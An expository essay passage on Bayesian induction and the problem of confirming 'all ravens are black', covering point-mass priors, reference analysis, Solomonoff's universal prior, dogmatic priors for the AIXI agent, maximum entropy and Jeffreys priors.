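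### A reserved probability for the law

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already taken the essential step in 1921, in response to Broad, by giving the general law its own prior probability, independent of the size of the population. In the simplest version, half the prior goes to θ = 1 exactly and the other half is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Statisticians call the first half a point mass because it puts positive probability on one exact value.

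If the law is true, n black ravens are certain. If it is false, the uniform half gives them a probability of 1/(n + 1). As *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows, the posterior probability of the law is then

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Here, the probability that every raven is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same probability that Laplace's rule gives for the next raven alone being black. The next raven can be an exception only if the law is false, which has probability 1/(n + 2). If the law is false, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next raven is an exception. The overall chance of an exception is therefore 1/(n + 2)². After 98 black ravens, it is one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 under the uniform prior.

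These chances shrink fast enough that their sum over an endless series of black ravens is finite, about 0.65, whereas the sum under the uniform prior is infinite. The product of the chances of a black raven at every step is exactly 1/2, the prior probability of the law.

The two priors disagree even before the first observation. Under the uniform prior, the chance that ten given ravens are all black is 1/11, or about 9%. With the point mass, it is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/11 = 6/11, or about 55%. (If each raven's color is like an independent coin toss, as under the simplest maximum entropy prior, it is 1/1,024.)

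Reserving half the prior for the law does little harm if the law is false. One white raven reduces the point mass to 0, and from then on, as Hutter notes, the predictions are the same as if the prior had been uniform from the start. The total log loss, including the loss on the white raven, is only ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than under the uniform prior. If the law is true, the total log loss never exceeds ln 2, while under the uniform prior it reaches 13.8 after a million ravens and keeps growing.

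Near-certainty still takes a great deal of evidence. The odds on the law after n black ravens are its prior odds multiplied by n + 1, so the first raven doubles the odds but the hundredth raises them by only 1%. By then, the alternatives that are still probable are mostly proportions close to 1, which predict black ravens almost as well as the law does. It takes about a million black ravens to raise the law's probability from one half to 0.999999, and about as many to raise it from one in a million to even odds. Black ravens are much weaker evidence than the earlier ten-to-one observations, six of which brought a one-in-a-million claim to even odds. People who are nearly certain of a law after a few hundred cases must have other grounds for it, such as knowing why it should hold.

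### How much to reserve

A prior of one half is convenient, but it needs a justification. In *Natural Induction*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) try to derive the number from general principles. They use reference analysis, an objective Bayesian method that chooses the prior to maximize the data's influence on the answer to a given question.

Their method gives a prior for how many members of a population have some property, and this prior puts more weight than the uniform one on values near "none" and "all". After a sample of n ravens, all black, from a population of N, the probability that all N are black is about the square root of n/N. For 1,000 ravens out of a million, that is about 3%, compared with Broad's 0.1%, but for a fixed sample size it still falls to 0 as the population grows.

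Berger and colleagues then change the question to whether all the members have the property. This question has only two answers, and reference analysis gives each a probability of one half. If the answer is no, they spread the remaining half over the other possible numbers in the same proportions as before. In a very large population, the posterior probability of the law after n favorable cases is then approximately

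√n / (√n + 0.56)

where 0.56 is 1/√π. This is noticeably more cautious than Jeffreys's simplest version, even though both start the law at one half, because more of the remaining prior lies on proportions close to 1, which are hard to tell apart from the law. The following figures are for an unlimited population.

| Black ravens seen | Uniform prior | Half on the law, rest uniform | Half on the law, rest as in Berger and colleagues |
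|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9999% | 99.94% |

Reaching 99% takes 98 ravens in the third column and about 3,100 in the fourth. Reaching 99.9999% takes about a million in the third and more than 300 billion in the fourth. The shape of the rest of the prior can therefore matter more than the size of the point mass.

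In the paper's example, a zoologist had marked 55 tortoises on a small island in the Galápagos and found the same shell modification in all of them. He estimated that 150 to 250 tortoises lived there and asked José Bernardo, one of the three statisticians, for the probability that every tortoise on the island had it. Broad's formula would have given between 22% and 37%. Bernardo's answer at the time, based on a point mass and a uniform remainder, was between 98.6% and 98.9%. The new method gives between 96.0% and 97.0%, and a 99.1% probability that the next unmarked tortoise has the modification.

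In a comment printed with the paper, Javier Girón and Elías Moreno also give the law a prior probability of one half, but they concentrate the remaining prior probability near θ = 1 because they think a test of an exact value should compare it with values close to it. Treating the population as very large, they get a probability between 59% and 87% for the tortoise law, depending on how strongly they concentrate the prior. Their probability for the next tortoise is about 99.8% in every case. In their rejoinder, Berger, Bernardo and Sun agree that sensitivity to the prior is worth studying, but they think it is useful in practice to have one prior to propose as a standard. In another comment, Dennis Lindley, who named Cromwell's rule, praised the paper but questioned the word "objective" because he thought all statistics was subjective.

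Raúl Rueda questioned whether there was a problem to solve. If one person in a million has a certain disease, the next person is very likely to be healthy, but it is very unlikely that everyone is, so the combination that Broad found troubling is correct. Brunero Liseo's comment suggests that the point mass makes sense when "all" has a scientific meaning that "nearly all" lacks, for example that a genetic mutation is absent from a population. There is no reason to single out "all" in a survey that looks for rare events.

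The derivation of one half is also limited because it considers only one law at a time. If someone asks instead whether none of the ravens are black, or whether exactly half are, reference analysis gives that claim one half too. At most one of these two claims and the original law can be true, yet their probabilities would add up to 1.5. The method gives a default for a single yes-or-no question, and anyone considering several rival laws must still divide the prior among them. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes Jeffreys's suggestion of setting aside equal amounts of the prior for the two extreme cases, "all" and "none". *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) works out a version with a quarter of the prior on each, in which the probability of the law after 100 black ravens is 98.1% instead of 99.0%. This reduction is small, but there are many more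 than two possible laws to divide the prior among.

### Solomonoff's prior

A coin might be exactly fair and a die might land on six exactly one time in six, so there seems to be as much reason to give point masses to 1/2 and 1/6 as to 0 and 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses which numbers should have them. As with the points on the dartboard, not every number between 0 and 1 can have a positive probability. But the numbers that a computer program can calculate to any desired precision are countable, so each of those can have one.

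In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this for every hypothesis a computer can express. The complexity K of a hypothesis, called its description length or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. The prior gives the hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no complete program is the beginning of another.

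Solomonoff's prior includes every pattern a program can produce, such as alternating colors, cycles and the digits of π. The prior probability of a sequence is approximately the chance that a computer given random bits as its program will produce output that begins with that sequence. The hypotheses no longer have to treat ravens as independent draws with a fixed chance of being black. Hutter points out that ornithologists don't sample ravens at random and that independent draws are a poor model of the sunrise.

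A program that prints "black" forever is short, so the law has a positive weight w. Hutter's proof that observations confirm it takes only a few steps:

1. Let M(n) be the prior probability that the first n ravens are all black. The law alone contributes w, so M(n) is at least w for every n.
2. M(n) can never rise as n grows, because a longer run of black ravens includes the shorter one.
3. A quantity that never rises and never falls below w must approach some limit c, which is at least w and therefore positive.
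4. The probability that the next m ravens are black, given the first n, is M(n + m)/M(n). As n grows, both numbers approach c, so the ratio approaches 1, however large m is.

The probability that all future ravens are black therefore approaches 1. The first step of this argument does not hold for the uniform prior, because its M(n) is 1/(n + 1), which has no positive lower bound.

The proof also shows that the probabilities of an exception, added up over all time, come to at most the natural logarithm of 1/w. For a law that takes 20 bits to describe, this is about 13.9. The argument works for any prior that gives the law a positive probability, including the simple point mass. Solomonoff's prior also covers every computable law at once, so nobody has to think of the right one in advance.

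A wider range of alternatives makes the predictions more cautious. One rival to the law is "black up to raven number n, then white". Black ravens up to that point don't count against it, and its weight depends on how many bits it takes to specify n. For most numbers, Hutter's bounds put the chance of an exception after n black ravens between roughly 1/n and 1/(n log² n), ignoring constant factors, which is much higher than the point-mass figure of about 1/n². The chance also rises at numbers with short descriptions, such as 2²⁰, so Solomonoff's prior gives the end of the world a higher probability on day 1,048,576 than on an ordinary day nearby. Hutter admits that this looks odd but doesn't find it completely absurd, since some things do happen on special dates, and he mentions the software problems that people anticipated for 1 January 2000.

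### Objections to Solomonoff's prior

Nobody can calculate the prior exactly. Finding the shortest program that prints a sequence requires knowing whether each shorter program will ever print it, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. One can only approximate the answer, for example by searching for a limited time and using the shortest program found so far.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, in effect the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. But someone could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a Solomonoff prior based on that language could favor ones after the tenth zero. Neth connects this to Nelson Goodman's riddle about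 "grue", a word for things that are green if already observed and blue if not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. To someone whose language treats "grue" as a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" might look like the simpler law.

The usual defense is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program for one machine can run on another through a translator, so two Solomonoff priors can differ on any sequence by at most a fixed factor, 2 to the power of the translator's length in bits. Neth explains that, by a standard theorem, their predictions therefore almost surely converge. But a translator of 1,000 bits, about as long as one line of text, allows a factor of about 10³⁰¹. Hutter concedes that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He suggests putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, which makes the predictions less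 sensitive to any "reasonable" choice of machine. This helps, but someone still has to decide which machines are reasonable.

Neth's dilemma is that computable approximations answer the first objection and convergence answers the second, but computable approximations need not converge. His argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which builds a sequence of zeros and ones against any given computable prior. Each bit after the first is 1 if the prior gives a 1 probability below one half, given the bits so far, and 0 otherwise. Each of these bits therefore has a probability of at most one half, so the first n bits together have a probability of at most 2/2ⁿ, and the whole sequence has probability 0. Since the prior is computable, so is the sequence, which means that it follows an exact law that a predictor with that prior can never learn.

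So every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable law. One approximation to Solomonoff's prior can give positive probability to a sequence that another rules out. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart which implies that at least one of the two must then give positive probability to their moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

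A defender can say that the uncomputable prior is the real one and the approximations are only tools for estimating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, because whatever the agent calculates and acts on is computable.

The dilemma is a strong objection to calling any usable prior universal, but a much weaker one to using a computable prior to reason about ravens. A computable prior can give a positive probability to "all ravens are black" and to every other law on a long list, and Hutter's proof then applies to each of them. Constructing the sequence that defeats a predictor also requires running that predictor at every step. There is no obvious reason to expect such a sequence in nature, though an opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce one.

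### When the learner also acts

The results so far assume that the learner's beliefs don't affect what it observes. When an agent chooses its own actions, its beliefs do affect what it observes, and a positive prior on every hypothesis then gives much less protection. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

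Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, however foolish. They construct an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates, an outcome they call hell. Their "dogmatic" prior mixes this environment with the ordinary prior at odds of 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number, so every computable environment still has a positive probability.

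Suppose ε is 0.01, so the agent starts out about 99% confident that deviating leads to hell. As long as it follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1. Deviating has an expected reward of at most 0.0099, even if the ordinary prior predicts a perfect reward for it, so the agent won't deviate while it expects more than 0.01 from the policy. A confidence of 99% is not especially extreme, and one observation of a harmless deviation would refute the belief, but the agent never makes that observation because it never deviates.

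In one example, an agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If the policy gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, an agent with the dogmatic prior will follow it and average 1/3, although random guessing would average 1/2. Similarly, an agent that chooses between slot machines can stay forever with the first one that pays anything.

This requires only a small change to the prior by the standards of the convergence argument. With ε at 0.01, any program for the original reference machine needs only seven extra bits on the machine that produces the dogmatic prior. Mixing in the hell environment adds at most about 5.3 to a passive predictor's total log loss over an infinite sequence, but it can determine every action an agent ever takes. Leike and Hutter regard such reference machines as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of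 a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later proves the result without needing the combined environment among the hypotheses. The proof gives each environment a twin that punishes deviations and makes the twin much more probable than the original.

There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward predicts bits well, because a threat about what happens after that can't influence it. Bayesian agents also eventually learn to act well in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look further and further ahead. Even under a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, and its errors concern the actions it never tries.

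The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that sometimes acts just to learn. Its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But to achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can meet this standard by entering a trap, a part of the environment that it can never leave, where the best policy is easy to find but may yield almost no reward.

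## Mathematical results: maximum entropy and objective Bayesian priors

### Jaynes's rule

Whether a reasoner can come to believe that all ravens are black depends on its prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't supply one. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a general way to choose it, the principle of maximum entropy. One lists the possibilities, writes down what one knows as constraints on their probabilities, and picks the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. Jon Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, quotes Jaynes's reason: this distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and any other would assume something one doesn't know. (Jon Williamson is not the Timothy Williamson who argued against infinitesimals.)

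If one knows nothing about a die except that it has six faces, the rule gives each face 1/6. Jaynes's best-known example adds one fact: the average roll is 4.5, not the 3.5 of a fair die. Many distributions have that average. One of them puts half the probability on four and half on five, but it rules out the other four faces for no reason, and its entropy is only 1 bit. The task is to maximize

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 4.5

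where pᵢ is the probability of face i. The standard method subtracts from H a multiple of each constraint, with unknown multipliers α and λ, and sets the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 − α − λi = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = e^(−λi) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−λi) over the six faces and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each face is therefore more probable than the one before by the same factor. An average of 4.5 requires λ to be about −0.37 and the factor to be about 1.45.

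| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Every other distribution with an average of 4.5 has lower entropy. Constraints on other averages give the same exponential form, with one multiplier per constraint.

### When the rule gives 0

An exponential is never 0, so every face has a positive probability when the average is 4.5. If the average is 6, the die must always land on six, so the other faces have probability 0. Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*, calls the general principle open-mindedness. It says that a possibility gets a positive probability if at least one distribution that fits the constraints gives it one. In finite problems, the maximum entropy rule satisfies this principle, so it gives 0 only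 where the constraints require it.

This is because entropy rises very steeply as an outcome's probability increases from 0. Suppose distributions P and Q both fit the constraints, but P assigns probability 0 to rolling a 1 and Q assigns it 0.1. If we mix a small share ε of Q into P, the mixture still has the right average. It assigns probability 0.1ε to rolling a 1, which adds 0.1ε × ln(1/(0.1ε)) to the entropy. The other faces can reduce the entropy by at most a fixed multiple of ε. As ε shrinks, the logarithm grows without limit, so for a small enough ε the gain is larger than the loss, which means P doesn't have the greatest entropy.

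Open-mindedness satisfies Cromwell's rule but sets no minimum probability. If a die's average roll is 5.99, maximum entropy gives a roll of one a probability of about one in ten billion. That figure assumes the average is exactly right, so Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed arguments applies. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the average is wrong and the die is fair, the probability of a one rises to at least one in 6,000.

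The main argument for the rule in finite problems is a theorem by the mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská. They listed principles that any sensible way of completing partial knowledge should obey. For example, renaming the possibilities shouldn't matter, irrelevant knowledge shouldn't change the answer, and a small change in what one knows should have a small effect. Another is to treat two facts as independent, given a third, if nothing one knows connects them. Landes lists six such principles, and only maximum entropy satisfies them all. Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, recalls that this result surprised them, and that critics later accused them of designing the principles to get it. The independence principle causes trouble for universal claims, though all six sound harmless.

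### Ten ravens

Suppose there are ten ravens, each either black or not, and nothing else is known about them. Maximum entropy assigns equal probability to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of colors. Any particular raven is then black with probability 1/2, which seems fair. But all ten are black in only one combination, which has probability 1/1,024, so the probability that at least one is not black is 99.9%. The probability that all ten are black would be 1/11 under a uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, and 6/11 if half the prior went to the law that all ravens are black and the rest was uniform. For 100 ravens, maximum entropy gives a probability of about one in 10³⁰ that all are black.

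Observing black ravens doesn't make the next one more likely to be black. The probability that the first ten ravens are black is 1/1,024 and the probability that the first eleven are is 1/2,048, so after ten black ravens the eleventh is still black with probability 1/2. The same would be true after a million. The probability that all 100 ravens are black rises as they are checked, but only because fewer remain. After 90 black ravens it is 1/1,024, the same as the initial probability that any ten ravens are all black. This is the limiting case of Carnap's continuum in which λ is infinite and the sample has no influence.

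To learn about one raven's color from another's, a reasoner must treat the colors as dependent, and any dependence lowers the entropy. The maximum entropy for the colors of ten ravens, each black or not black, is 10 bits. The uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, which leads to Laplace's rule, has about 8.4 bits. Maximizing entropy therefore rules out learning from experience unless a constraint makes the colors dependent.

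The distribution is also much less neutral than it looks. Of all the ways to make each of 1,000 ravens either black or not black, more than 99% have between 450 and 550 black ravens. Someone who gives every combination the same probability is therefore undecided about each raven but nearly certain, before seeing any, that about half of all ravens are black.

### The cost of being prepared for the worst

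Williamson defends the rule with an argument about losses. He sets out five conditions on the loss a person should expect from a belief when they don't yet know what decisions they will face. For example, full belief in a truth should incur no loss, and losses on independent questions should add up. The conditions imply that the loss is logarithmic, like the log score. Among the probabilities that fit the evidence, those with the greatest entropy then have the smallest worst-case expected loss, at least when the evidence consists of constraints on finitely many particular facts.

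For a single raven, a forecast of 1/2 has a log loss of 0.69 whatever the raven's color, while a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3 if the raven isn't black. But preparing for the worst case becomes a poor tradeoff as the number of ravens grows. The table below shows the total log loss over 1,000 ravens.

| What the ravens turn out to be | Maximum entropy | Uniform prior on the proportion |
|---|---|---|
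| All black | 693.1 | 6.9 |
| 500 black and 500 not | 693.1 | 696.4 |

The second row is the worst case for the uniform prior. Because the maximum entropy reasoner doesn't learn, its loss is 3.3 lower than the uniform prior's in that case, but 686 higher if the law is true. Accepting that difference makes sense only for a reasoner who is almost sure that nature has no regularities or that an opponent is choosing the colors. The loss argument shows that maximum entropy is the safest choice in its own terms, but not that one should want that kind of safety when watching birds.

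### Adding what the sample shows

Defenders of maximum entropy can say that the ten-raven example leaves out the evidence. Jon Williamson's version of objective Bayesianism has three norms, and only the third calls for entropy:

- Structural: degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.
- Evidential: they should respect the evidence, and in particular match known frequencies. Someone who knows that a pack of cards is complete should believe to degree 0.25 that the next card is a club.
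- Equivocation: they should otherwise be spread as evenly as possible. If an experiment has four possible outcomes and the first has a known probability of 0.1, each of the others gets 0.3.

On this view, past observations of ravens affect belief through the evidential norm. A statistician who has seen 100 ravens, all black, can say with 95% confidence that at least 97% of ravens are black, because a lower proportion would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Williamson would turn this into the constraint that the probability of the next raven being black lies between 0.97 and 1. Maximizing entropy then gives the value in that range closest to 1/2, which is 0.97. Laplace's rule gives 0.99, so the two methods roughly agree about the next raven.

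Maximum entropy and Laplace's rule give very different probabilities for longer runs. The same constraint applies to every unseen raven, but no constraint links one unseen raven to another, so maximum entropy makes them independent. The probability that the next 1,000 are all black is then 0.97 to the power of 1,000, or less than one in ten trillion, compared with 9% under Laplace's rule. The reply therefore allows learning about the next case, but it supports the universal claim even less than the prior that had seemed to support it too little.

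It also moves most of the induction outside the rule. Someone has to choose the confidence level and decide that the observed ravens are a fair sample. Williamson accepts this and counts it as an advantage over Carnap, who built one way of learning into the logic. A separate statistical step lets one treat observations as interchangeable only when that is reasonable. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?*, a critical review of Williamson's 2010 book, agrees that evidence should shape belief but describes the method as surprising, since statisticians usually regard conditionalizing a prior on the data as the essence of Bayesianism.

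Choosing the end of the interval may also look odd. Paris discusses a simpler case, a coin about which we have no information. Maximum entropy gives heads a probability of 1/2. If we then add that heads is at least as likely as tails, its probability must lie between 1/2 and 1. The rule still gives 1/2, and critics think 3/4 would be more sensible. Paris answers that the rule is for choosing what to believe, not for estimating the coin's true bias, and that someone who already gave heads 1/2 learns nothing from being told that its probability is at least 1/2. This is a good answer if the added statement only repeats one's own belief. It works less well for the ravens, where the interval comes from a sample and gives information about an actual proportion.

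A different kind of constraint, one that relates individuals to each other, would allow real learning. Suppose we know only that two ravens have the same color with probability 0.9. Maximum entropy gives "both black" and "neither black" probability 0.45 each, and each of the two mixed cases 0.05. The first raven is black with probability 1/2, but if we see that it is black, the probability that the second is black rises to 0.9. Most people think that members of a species resemble each other, and they can express that belief as a constraint of this kind. But they must also supply the number 0.9, which determines how fast they learn.

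### What the rule says about infinitely many individuals

In *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022) extend the rule to a language with infinitely many named individuals. Entropy over infinitely many individuals can be infinite, so they compare the entropies of two probability functions on the first n individuals. One function counts as having greater entropy if its entropy is higher for every n from some point on. Without any premises, the function with maximal entropy gives every assignment of black or non-black to the first n ravens the same probability, 1/2ⁿ. "All ravens are black" therefore has a probability of exactly 0, like an endless run of heads with a fair coin.

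They prove more generally that every sentence that names no individual gets a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Under this function, two sentences that mention no individual in common are independent, so the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities. A sentence that names no individual has none in common with itself, so it is independent of itself. Its probability p must therefore equal p × p, which is true only of 0 and 1.

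Some universal claims get probability 1. One is "every raven fears some raven", because the chance that a given raven fears none of the first n ravens is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. "Some raven is black" also gets 1. A reasoner who follows the rule therefore gives every general claim the language can express a probability of 0 or 1, and so is certain about all of them before seeing any evidence. This certainty isn't forced, because with no premises every probability function is allowed, including some that give "all ravens are black" a positive probability. The rule guarantees open-mindedness for finite problems, but not for general claims about an infinite population.

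Observations can't change these certainties. Williamson reports a theorem that covers a wide class of premises, including any consistent set of reports about particular individuals. Given such premises, every sentence that names no individual keeps the probability of 0 or 1 it had before. Observing a million black ravens leaves the probability of "all ravens are black" at 0. Barnett and Paris proposed a different way of handling infinity, which solves the problem for a finite population and then lets the population grow. The two methods agree in the cases researchers have worked out so far, so the certainties don't seem to depend on which one is used.

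The exception is a premise that gives the law itself a positive probability. Suppose the evidence, perhaps from genetics, supports "all ravens are black" to degree 0.7. Maximizing entropy keeps that probability and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over all the colorings. Any given raven is then black with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. For a law with probability c, Landes and colleagues give the probability that the first n ravens are all black as c + (1 − c)/2ⁿ.

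Someone who takes this as a prior and conditionalizes on what they see becomes almost certain of the law very quickly. The only alternative to the law is that each raven independently has a 50% chance of being black, so each black raven doubles the odds on the law. A prior of one in a million reaches even odds after 20 black ravens, instead of the million or so needed with a uniform alternative, and about 99.9999% after 40. This speed is dangerous because if 99% of ravens are black, a run of 40 black ones still has a 67% chance of happening, and it would make the reasoner almost certain of a false law. Someone who instead keeps 0.7 as a fixed premise will stay at 0.7 however many black ravens appear, until they change the premise through a separate judgment about the evidence.

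The method can also fail when a premise starts with probability 0. For a premise such as "some raven is feared by every raven", there may be no probability function with maximal entropy. Landes and colleagues compare this to the familiar difficulty of updating on an event of probability 0.

### Entropy over hypotheses

One can spread belief over hypotheses about ravens in general instead of spreading it evenly over the colors of individual ravens. A comment on *putting in the numbers*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains the difference with a three-sided die whose average roll is 2.5. Maximum entropy applied to the outcome of a roll gives the faces one, two and three probabilities of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Spreading belief evenly over all the possible weights of the die with that average gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625 for the next roll. The two methods give similar probabilities,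 but only the second lets a reasoner learn from the rolls. After the die lands on three, the probability of another three rises from 62.5% to 63.3% under the second method and stays at 61.6% under the first.

Masterton (2015), in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian*, proposes a similar change to Williamson's theory. He objects to some of the beliefs that Williamson's third norm requires, and would apply the norm to distributions over hypotheses about chance instead of to the final probabilities.

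This restores learning, but the probability of a universal claim now depends on the list of hypotheses. Suppose a biologist considers eleven possible proportions of black ravens: 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/11. After ten black ravens, the law that all ravens are black has a probability of 67%, and after 100 it has more than 99.99%. If the biologist uses steps of 0.1% instead, there are 1,001 hypotheses, and the same 100 black ravens give the law a probability of only 9.6%. As the steps get smaller, the law's prior probability approaches 0 and the prior approaches the uniform prior over all proportions.

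Another option is to minimize the relative entropy Σ p ln(p/q), which moves p away from a starting distribution q only as far as the constraints require. If q is uniform, this is Jaynes's rule. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, recommend minimizing relative entropy to complete partial knowledge as undogmatically as possible. They also want q to leave room for confirming universal claims. q must have this property from the start, because the method can preserve it but not create it.

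### Jeffreys and reference priors

Statisticians usually work with an unknown quantity such as the proportion θ of ravens that are black, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Spreading belief evenly over such a quantity is ambiguous. A prior that is uniform over θ gives a 10% chance that more than 90% of ravens are black. One could just as well choose a prior that is uniform over θ², the chance that two randomly chosen ravens are both black, and the same claim would then have a probability of 19%.

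Harold Jeffreys found a rule that avoids this conflict. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data depends on the unknown quantity. For one raven, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the density is proportional to

1/√(θ(1 − θ))

The Jeffreys prior for θ, the proportion of ravens that are black, puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. It gives a probability of about 20% that more than 90% of ravens are black, and applying Jeffreys' rule to θ² instead of θ gives the same probability.

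Jeffreys's rule gives slightly more extreme predictions than Laplace's. After n black ravens, the next one is black with probability (n + ½)/(n + 1), which is 95.5% after ten, compared with 91.7% under Laplace's rule. Before any observations, the chance that ten ravens are all black is 17.6%, about twice the figure for the uniform prior. But like the uniform prior, Jeffreys's prior gives probability 0 to the law that all ravens are black, which is why Jeffreys used a separate point mass for testing laws.

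Reference priors, which Berger, Bernardo and Sun used for the tortoises, generalize the idea. They maximize the average relative entropy of the posterior from the prior for a very large sample. For a single unknown such as θ, the result is normally Jeffreys's prior. So the method gives the law probability 0 if the question is what proportion of cases fit it, and the one half that Berger and colleagues found if the question is whether all of them do.

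Jeffreys's rule also depends on the plan for collecting data. Suppose an ornithologist intends to watch until the first raven that isn't black, instead of watching a fixed number. This changes the Fisher information and gives a prior with infinite weight near θ = 1. As long as every raven has been black, the posterior can't be made to add up to 1, and the natural limiting prediction is that the next raven will be black with probability 1. Jaynes argued for the prior 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which has infinite weight near both 0 and 1, as a description of complete ignorance about a chance. His example was an unfamiliar chemical, which will probably dissolve in water either every time or never. With that prior, one success makes further success certain in the limit. This may be a reasonable approximation for chemicals, but it is a bad rule for anything that can have exceptions.

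Methods that avoid using a prior can be just as extreme. *From Hume to Jaynes* describes a recent proposal to replace probability with "confidence", a measure based on how often a procedure succeeds in the long run. After any unbroken series of sunrises, the confidence that the sun will always rise is exactly 1, and the first failure reduces it to 0. The paper objects that this number is a rule for when to accept a claim, not a degree of belief. Interpreted as a probability, it would mean full certainty after a single sunrise.

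### Dividing up the possibilities

Probabilities under Jaynes's rule depend on how the possibilities are described, which is the dependence Jeffreys tried to remove. For example, the probability that ten ravens are all black depends on how many colors are listed. If the options are black and not black, it is 1 in 1,024. If they are black, white and brown, each color gets probability 1/3 and the result falls to 1 in 59,049. With ten colors, it is 1 in 10 billion.

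The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made the objection with a die. He described each roll by the number on top and whether that number is less than, equal to or greater than the sum of the side faces an observer can see. Fourteen such descriptions are possible, and only one of them has a 1 on top. Maximum entropy gives rolling a 1 a probability of 1/6 when applied to the six faces, but 1/14 when applied to the fourteen descriptions.

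Paris replies that the second calculation leaves out what everybody knows about dice. The statement that exactly one of 14 things will happen includes nothing about a cube or its symmetry. For an irregular solid with 14 numbered sides, 1/14 would be the sensible answer, and grouping the sides into six sets would give a misleading 1/6. The error is in how the constraints were written down, because the rule requires them to include everything relevant that one knows. Paris admits that this makes the rule seriously difficult to use in everyday situations, since nobody can list all their knowledge or say exactly which parts are relevant.

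His reply is convincing for dice, whose symmetry is common knowledge, but less useful for universal claims, which often have no symmetry to appeal to. No known fact about ravens determines whether "all are black" should count as one possibility among 1,024, among eleven or among two.

Williamson suggests using whatever basic possibilities one's language can express. He argues that languages evolve to describe the world efficiently, so their categories contain indirect evidence about it. Adding unrelated predicates leaves many answers unchanged. For example, learning a word for "heavy" doesn't alter the probability that a raven is black. But splitting "not black" into "white" and "brown" does alter it if they are treated as mutually exclusive basic possibilities. A language can also be good for identifying birds without being good for estimating how uniform they are.

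Continuous quantities may have no basic possibilities. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2020), in *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture*, call the use of maximum entropy there "notoriously problematic". Even for finite populations, its connection with simple counting is limited. The random-worlds method counts every arrangement of a population that fits what one knows and gives each the same weight. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* finds that this method is closely connected to maximum entropy when the language describes only properties of individuals. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* finds that the connection doesn't cover richer languages, and that general claims interact with statistical information in ways that entropy alone can't handle.

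### The subjective Bayesian case

Subjective Bayesians see all this as evidence that there is no uniquely correct prior. Every rule above needs a choice that the rule doesn't determine, such as a list of possibilities, a confidence level or a question. They prefer to treat the prior as a personal judgment and state it openly. Someone who thinks that ravens of one species tend to be alike can give the law that all ravens are black a prior of 1/2, and someone who knows about albino birds can give it 1%. If each spreads the rest of their prior uniformly over the proportion of black ravens, seeing 1,000 black ravens brings them to 99.9% and 91%, and their disagreement shrinks because neither started at 0.

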